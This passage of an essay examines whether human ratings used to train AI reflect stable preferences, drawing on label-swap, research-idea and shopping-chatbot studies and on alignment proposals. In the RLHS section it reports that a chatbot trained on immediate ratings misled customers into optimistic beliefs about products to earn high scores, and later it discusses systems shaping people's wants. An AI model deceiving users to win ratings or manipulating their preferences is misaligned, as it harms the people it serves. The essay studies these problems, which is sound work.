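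But people have most reason to guess when two answers are close, so guesses are unlikely to be spread evenly. The smaller model reversed 40 percent of its verdicts when Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs, and 23 percent when Wu swapped those on the clearest 30 percent. Swapping half of all labels at random leaves no information about preferences, but the model trained on those labels still tended to score longer answers higher. When Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, a model trained on the original labels scored its picks no better than random ones. The first model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought its picks were steadily improving.

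### What a missed swap proves

The experiment with human workers does not show that real datasets contain such errors. Wu recorded each worker's choice before swapping anything, so the label a company would use was the one the worker picked. A missed swap would corrupt the data only if someone later asked annotators to confirm or revise their choices. Wu would have had to ask for the original choices again to find out whether they were arbitrary, and the paper lists that as future work.

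Someone can also prefer an answer for a good reason and fail to recognize it a moment later. Noticing a swap requires remembering the text, and the workers had little reason to memorize 20 pairs of short answers to strangers' questions. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, since the workers agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56 percent of the time. An annotator who had chosen a plain note of condolence would surely be more likely to object if the next page showed the letter in the dead woman's voice as their choice.

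The experiment is much better evidence about reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings, and people preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences between the stockings that did not exist. Wu's workers showed that people can do the same for AI answers. If a company asks the annotator to justify the 5, a fluent paragraph about warmth and honesty is weak evidence that those qualities led the annotator to give that rating.

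The explanation may also change the preference. Wu cites an experiment in which people's swapped choices of faces influenced their later choices, and another in which people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. This is stronger evidence for construction than people's failure to notice the swaps, because a false belief about a past choice helped to produce a new preference. It does not show that people had no preference to begin with, since someone can talk themselves out of a real one. But it makes asking again a harder test to interpret, because an annotator who has written a paragraph defending the 5 may well give the letter another 5 a month later, possibly because of that paragraph.

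## Expert ratings of new AI research ideas before and after they are tried

Asking an annotator the same question twice can show whether the answer is stable, but not whether the annotator would change it after learning how things turned out. This is easier to study with research ideas, because someone can carry them out. In two linked studies, three researchers at Stanford University compared expert ratings of the same ideas before and after other researchers had tried them.

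### Ideas on paper

For the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language technology researchers $300 each to write one idea. All the ideas concerned prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to a language model, because someone could test such ideas within a few months. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Without near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained, and the system ranked these by comparing them in pairs.

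A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's ideas from the human ones did no better than chance. Without knowing where the ideas came from, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, and 5.19 for excitement, compared with 4.55. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 had thought of their idea on the spot.

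Reviewers seem to have cared most about how exciting and novel an idea was. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. They also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether both halves would put the idea in the same group, top or bottom. The halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66.0 and 71.9 percent of the time.

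### After a hundred hours of work

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers, some of whom had taken part in the first study, scored the papers without knowing whose ideas they were.

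| Average score, from 1 to 10 | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. It is less certain that they ended up worse, because with only 43 ideas, none of the differences between the two groups after execution was statistically significant.

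Luck may have exaggerated the fall. Before execution, the AI ideas in this smaller sample led the human ones by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, compared with about 0.4 points among all the ideas in the first study. If the extra lead came from unusually generous reviewers, it would have disappeared anyway. If we measure the fall from the full set's lead instead, the AI ideas lost a little over one point relative to the human ones, rather than 1.8.

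An idea's first score also predicted its second poorly. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI's ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. The strongest correlation on any measure was −0.32, for the excitement of the AI's ideas, and with 24 ideas even that could be due to chance. But reviewers in the first study agreed so little that their scores couldn't predict much, so the correlations would probably have been low even if the ideas had been scored twice without anyone running an experiment.

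Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the leading models, so the studies are weak evidence of how good AI-generated research ideas are today. They are still useful evidence about the reviewers.

### Three reasons to change a rating

Suppose a reviewer gives an idea a 6 for excitement and would give it a 3 after seeing the results. There are at least three possible reasons:

- She learned a fact. She always wanted a method that beats its rivals, and this one doesn't.
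- Her standard changed. She first cared mainly about originality and now cares more about careful experiments.
- She had no standard for this kind of idea until the results gave her something definite to react to.

Only the last of these means that she had no valuation to report at the start.

The reviewers' comments are good evidence that some of them had a standard for judging an idea but didn't know how well the idea would work. One wrote that an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" but would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments were successful and thorough. That reviewer could already say what a good result would be worth. After a different AI idea was executed, another reviewer gave it a low score, saying that the method was not much better than a basic alternative.

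Other evidence suggests that the standard changed. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which reviewers of the bare ideas had rarely mentioned. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but their overall score fell by 0.63, so reviewers were apparently considering something else too, perhaps the quality of the experiments. A new concern with rigor could explain why the AI's ideas fell further, if they were weaker in that respect, but greater strictness towards every paper could not.

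The fall in novelty scores is the hardest to explain by reviewers learning how the experiment turned out, since a method that fails is just as original. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work only when they read a full paper. They could also count anything published before December 2024 as earlier work, but newer publications should have lowered the novelty scores of the human ideas too, and those scores did not change. Perhaps reviewers who had only a proposal to read took "novel" partly to mean "promising".

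Si and colleagues can rule out some other explanations. Prejudice against AI is unlikely to be the cause, because the reviewers didn't know who had written the ideas. The people carrying out the ideas changed details of the experiments but none of the proposed methods. For six ideas, all from AI, they replaced a planned study of human judgments with automatic scoring, but leaving out these six did not change the conclusions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later analysis of how research develops, concludes that the gap comes from both the ideas and the judges.

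The design can't distinguish a changed standard from one that reviewers formed only when they saw the results, because both would produce the same scores. It also compares averages from two largely separate groups, so it doesn't show whether any individual changed their mind. A better test would ask reviewers beforehand what score each possible result would deserve. A reviewer might say 7 if the method clearly beats the best alternative and 4 if it only matches it. If the method then matches the alternative and she gives it a 4, she has learned a fact and applied the standard she already had. If she gives it a 2, her standard has changed or was never firm. Asking for these scores in two equivalent ways at the start would help to tell which.

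Several papers from 2026 build on the two studies without repeating them. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, notes that an idea's value is "only weakly observable" when someone proposes it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the kinds of problems and methods that people and models choose when they start from the same earlier papers, and does not use ratings. *ResearchStudio-Idea* cites a study called HindSight, in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. The model may have been a bad judge, but a truly original idea is also less likely to match what other researchers do.

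Larger comparisons may soon be practical. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes systems that carry out ideas automatically and use the results as feedback. If these systems work well enough, comparing ratings from before and after an idea is tried will no longer take an expert a hundred hours.

### Shopping advice, rated twice

An experiment with shopping advice shows what happens when people learn a fact but keep judging by the same standard. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learn to make customers optimistic instead of giving them good advice. They trained one version of a small language model on ratings given right after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A larger language model stood in for the customers during training.

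They then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots to shop for a product. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

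The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
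| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how good their decisions were.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of calculating what advice is worth. In a simplified form:

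foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, θ)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s, θ)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U is how good it is for the customer, and θ is the customer's preferences. The customer's beliefs after the conversation are b, while p comes from a model of the world that the chatbot's answer can't influence. Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot convinces the customer there is a 90 percent chance that a television has 8K resolution, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 10 percent, the hindsight value is −0.8. Training on the foresight value rewards the chatbot for being persuasive even when it is wrong.

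Both formulas contain the same θ, so the theory assumes that the customer's preferences existed from the start. That was reasonable in this experiment, because the researchers had told people what to look for. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is strong evidence that people can misjudge whether advice serves their aims, but it doesn't show whether they would have had any aims if the researchers hadn't supplied them.

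Hindsight would help an annotator less with the letter written in a dead woman's voice. A simulation might predict that her son would reread it every night for a year, but the annotator would still have to decide whether the rereading was a comfort or a harm.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many experts came to admire the move.

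AlphaGo's move was unprecedented, and the commentators' first reaction was a poor guide to how good it was, but they never doubted that the aim was to win. One victory doesn't prove that any particular move was good, but players can test a move by playing on from the same position many times. People who agree on the goal can eventually agree on whether a new way of pursuing it is good.

When a goal is new, more results may not help, because people have not settled what would count as success. Research ideas fall somewhere between this case and a move in a game, where the goal is settled. Asking whether a prompting method makes a model more accurate is much like asking whether a move helps to win. But how exciting the result is depends on what researchers want their field to achieve, which they may revise as the field changes.

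The letter can also be seen either way. If everyone agreed that its purpose was to help the son through his first month of grief, researchers could follow recipients to find out whether such letters help. But people may disagree about whether a mother's voice should keep addressing her son after her death, even if he likes it. Receiving the letters could also change what he cares about, as becoming a parent can.

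### When the only new fact is the author

Si and colleagues didn't tell their reviewers which ideas came from an AI. Other researchers have told people that an AI made something, without changing the work itself, and found that this usually lowers ratings.

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people evaluated creative writing. Telling readers that an AI had written a text lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. In one experiment in the *Online Appendix*, 2,753 people read short fiction by ChatGPT, and some were told instead that a participant in an earlier study had written it. Those who were told it was by ChatGPT rated it as less creative, less enjoyable and lower in quality. They also thought it was less authentic and had taken less effort. When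 the researchers controlled for either belief, the label no longer lowered the ratings. But people gave all these answers in the same survey, so some may have said the story took little effort because they didn't like it.

The effect also appears in visual art. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of experiments. The penalty was small for how people perceived a work and how much they liked it, and moderate for how meaningful or skilled they thought it was and how they otherwise understood it. It varied considerably between studies, which suggests that it is not a fixed response to AI. The experiments date from January 2017 to September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, so they can't show whether people have since grown used to AI art.

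A label can even affect judgments of novelty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less novel, beautiful and meaningful when labeled as AI-made. If the reviewers of research ideas had known which ones came from an AI, the AI's lead on novelty might have been smaller.

One can argue that these people made no mistake, because who made something is part of what it is. Most people would rather have a letter their mother wrote than a stranger's exact copy, even though the words are the same. On this view, a label tells people that they are getting a different outcome, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcome in different ways. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked readers who said they would pay more for human writing why they would. Of these readers, 81 percent said it was more meaningful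 and 64 percent said they cared about writers' livelihoods, both of which are reasons to care about where a story came from.

But beliefs about authorship also affect how people judge the writing itself. Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the same story, written by GPT-4. Those who knew that an AI had written it found it more predictable and less atmospheric than those who thought it was by Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall. In an experiment on literary style, Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that the same features could count for or against a text depending on its authorship label. Caring about who wrote a text doesn't explain why the same sentence should seem better or worse written.

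What people will pay may not match how they rate a story. Before readers rated the story, Abel and Johnson stopped them halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would work for it. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to encourage honest answers. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Even readers who said they valued human writing more would not pay significantly less for the AI's story, although they rated it half a standard deviation lower.

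So the label changed ratings but not prices, much as changing the response mode can reverse a preference between gambles. Perhaps the ratings expressed an attitude to AI that doesn't affect what people do. But someone halfway through a story may pay to learn the ending regardless of who wrote it, and small private payments are a weak test of principles. The human label also named an admired writer, so his reputation may explain some of the difference in ratings.

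For a company training a chatbot, the penalty matters less if annotators compare two answers they know are both from an AI, since it may lower both ratings equally. It matters more when they have to guess whether an AI wrote each answer. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that how much people like a picture is linked to whether they think a person made it, whichever question they are asked first. Authorship almost certainly matters for the letter in the dead woman's voice, and an annotator who ignores it to judge the writing fairly would leave out the main thing the son might object to.

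### Aiming at something other than a fixed preference

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a system that learns only which options people chose will generalize badly to new options. They propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these evaluations against each other if possible, and finally decides. The model can leave two options unranked when the person has no way to weigh the evaluations.

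Novelty is one of their examples of a standard that can't be observed directly in an object, as color or length can. Judging whether a paper is novel requires comparing it with what researchers in the field already know. This may explain some of the fall in Si and colleagues' scores, since reviewers who read a full paper could make that comparison more carefully.

Tan and colleagues accept that a single reward score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they want developers to aim for standards of a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This would let a chatbot refuse to deceive a grieving son even if annotators liked the deceptive letter. But people would also have to construct standards for such letters, and the result could depend on who took part and how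 they were asked. The advantage is that they would have to give reasons, which others could challenge.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and make changes in people's preferences part of what an AI system has to manage. At each step, their model tracks the state of the world, a person's preferences and the person's beliefs, all of which the AI's actions can change. The system should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

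- It should not set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

One objection is that a system allowed to shape preferences can succeed by making people want whatever it provides. The constraint on looking back doesn't prevent this, because it uses the person's final preferences, which the system helped to form. A son who has come to depend on the letters might sincerely approve of them.

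Kanwal and Tran reply that AI systems will influence preferences whether or not anyone plans it, so developers should measure and limit the influence. Under a stricter rule by Carroll and others, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real cases.

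Their own limit compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under some baseline:

influence at time t = distance between (expected preferences with the AI) and (expected preferences under the baseline)

One cap limits this distance at each step, and another limits its total over time. Suppose the son's wish for more letters would be 3 out of 10 after a year without them and 8 after a year with them. The distance is 5, which would exceed a cap of 3. If the baseline were a year with a grief counselor who encouraged him to write to his mother and imagine her replies, his wish might be 6. The distance would then be 2, and the same letters would be allowed. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision, and that comparing with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences already harm them, as in addiction.

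The limit also requires someone to measure the son's preferences, and Kanwal and Tran themselves say that measuring preferences helps to construct them. If he were asked on one form how much he would miss the letters, and on another whether he would like to move on from them, his answers could differ on how far the AI had changed him. The developer would need to know which form to trust before it could tell whether the system had stayed within its limit.
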